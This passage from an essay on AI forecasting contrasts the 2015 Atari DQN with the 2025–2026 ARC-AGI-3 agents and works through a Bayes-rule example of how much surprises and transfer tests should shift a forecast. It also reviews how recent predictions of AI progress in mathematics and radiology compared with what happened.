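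OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model with which artificial general intelligence arrived, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize replied that even a perfect score on its games would not prove this, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems yet struggles to work out what its user wants. Even so, GPT-6 Astra is a far more general agent than anything in the Atari work. A single trained network learned dozens of unfamiliar games, and ARC Prize found that it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels.

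### What text added

A reader of the 2015 Atari paper who predicted general game-playing agents within about a dozen years would have been right, but would probably have expected them to come from larger versions of the DQN trained on more games. The agents that did well on ARC-AGI-3 had first learned from an enormous amount of text.

A competition in summer 2025 shows roughly what the older approach could do. The winner, StochasticGoose, was a small network that used simple reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the screen, and it tried those more often. In one game it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned what it could click on. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that it finished 18 levels of the secret games but used 255,964 actions, and that it scored 12.58 percent.

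Entries that used a language model had finished fewer levels at that point, none more than five. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a program that did no learning and only kept a map of the screens it had seen, and an entry of this type finished 12. But on the score that counts efficiency, an entry with a language model did better, with 8.04 percent for its five levels, while the map-keeping program scored 3.64 percent for its 12.

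ARC Prize admitted that some of these early games were too easy to solve by brute force. StochasticGoose's developer, Dries Smit, called the system brute force in an interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe and explained why its performance collapsed once efficiency counted for more.

Smit's team, Tufa Labs, then switched to a language model. Its next system, The Duck, is a freely available model with 27 billion weights that plays by writing and running short programs. It won a mid-season prize in June 2026. The team told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base models and the ability to read images, and that hand-made tools made the model play worse. Faisal reports that by December Tufa Labs had won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. The games and scoring had changed since 2025, so the two percentages aren't comparable, but the same team had tried both approaches and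 chose the language model.

Pre-training on text wasn't enough by itself either. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that in 2026, models with no further training in reasoning still did poorly on the first and easiest set of ARC puzzles, from 2019. Progress on those puzzles began when models learned to reason at length before answering, which they learn largely through reinforcement learning. One exception to the importance of text is a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, which scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard for the second set of puzzles, according to Faisal.

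So one of the ingredients was already present in the Atari work, but little in that work indicated how fast later agents would learn. The DQN trained on each game for about 38 days of play, whereas the median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes, and GPT-6 Astra usually needed fewer actions than the median human. The DQN lacked the ability to carry learning into a new situation, as Hassabis had pointed out in 2015, and nothing about the tunnel suggested where that ability would come from.

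### How far a surprise should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true) / (chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that a certain line of research will produce a general agent within ten years. The numbers in this example are invented.

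| Evidence | Chance if true | Chance if false | Odds multiplied by | 20 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published surprise | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| A passed transfer test | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 71% |
| A failed transfer test | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 12% |

A surprising strategy is weak evidence of general capability because researchers publish their most striking runs, and even an approach that doesn't lead to general capability will probably produce a surprise. An agent with narrow skills would rarely pass a well-designed transfer test, so passing one is strong evidence.

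Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it, because a promising line of research often fails early tests. A failure here only cuts the odds by about half. A forecaster who heard about both the tunnel and the *ToyBox* failure would end up at about 16 percent, slightly below the starting point. This assumes the two pieces of evidence are independent.

Independence matters more when the list of surprises is long. Ten independent surprises that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by 58 and take the forecaster from 20 percent to 94 percent. But the anecdotes on a list were all selected in the same way. If reward-driven training regularly produces odd strategies whether or not it leads to general agents, the tenth anecdote adds almost no evidence to the first nine.

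The same reasoning applies to ARC-AGI-3. If companies could have trained on similar games, and this raised a narrow agent's chance of passing from 5 percent to 25, a pass would multiply the odds by 2 rather than 10, and the forecaster would move from 20 percent to 33. Much of the disagreement about what the 2026 scores show is about how likely a narrow agent would be to pass.

Ganguli and colleagues (2022) argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that language models' overall performance at predicting text improves predictably with scale, while particular abilities are hard to foresee. Anyone who accepts this should expect surprises fairly often, and so shouldn't revise their views much after each one.

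### How forecasts have done

Recent forecasters have mostly expected too little of AI. An early example is Go, where AlphaGo beat a world champion a decade before many experts thought possible, according to Hassabis. Someone who concluded in 2016 that experts' forecasts were too slow would have done well, but the evidence for that conclusion was the result of the match rather than any one move.

The writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems,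 by the end of 2026. AI solved 40 percent a year early and 94 percent by September 2026.

The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a proof for one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and the mathematician Levent Alpöge has since proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to foresee such a result. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Marcus had been largely right about what the Breakout agents had learned, but knowing those agents' limits did not help much in predicting what other systems would do.

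Todd attributes his forecasting errors to how he read the trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he forecast a pace about halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2 to 4 percent on a test can be as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. Neither mistake came from paying too little attention to surprising anecdotes.

Eighteen months is a short period, and progress during it was unusually fast. Forecasts about effects on the wider world have also been more accurate than forecasts about abilities. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

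In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists at reading scans within five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece, quotes his explanation of why he was wrong. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only interpreted scans. He was closer on the ability to read scans, since by his count regulators have approved about a hundred AI systems for it. He mistook one task for the whole job, much as someone might mistake a clever strategy in one game for skill at games in general.

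Simple extrapolation has sometimes worked well. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, up from 0.43 percent for the model before it. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the newsletter writer Alberto remarked that if the trend continued, models would master the test by the end of the year. They did so by September on the adapted setup, and by December the best score on the standard setup had reached 81.2 percent. But this extrapolation was possible only once scores had begun to rise, and in March every leading model was still below 1 percent.
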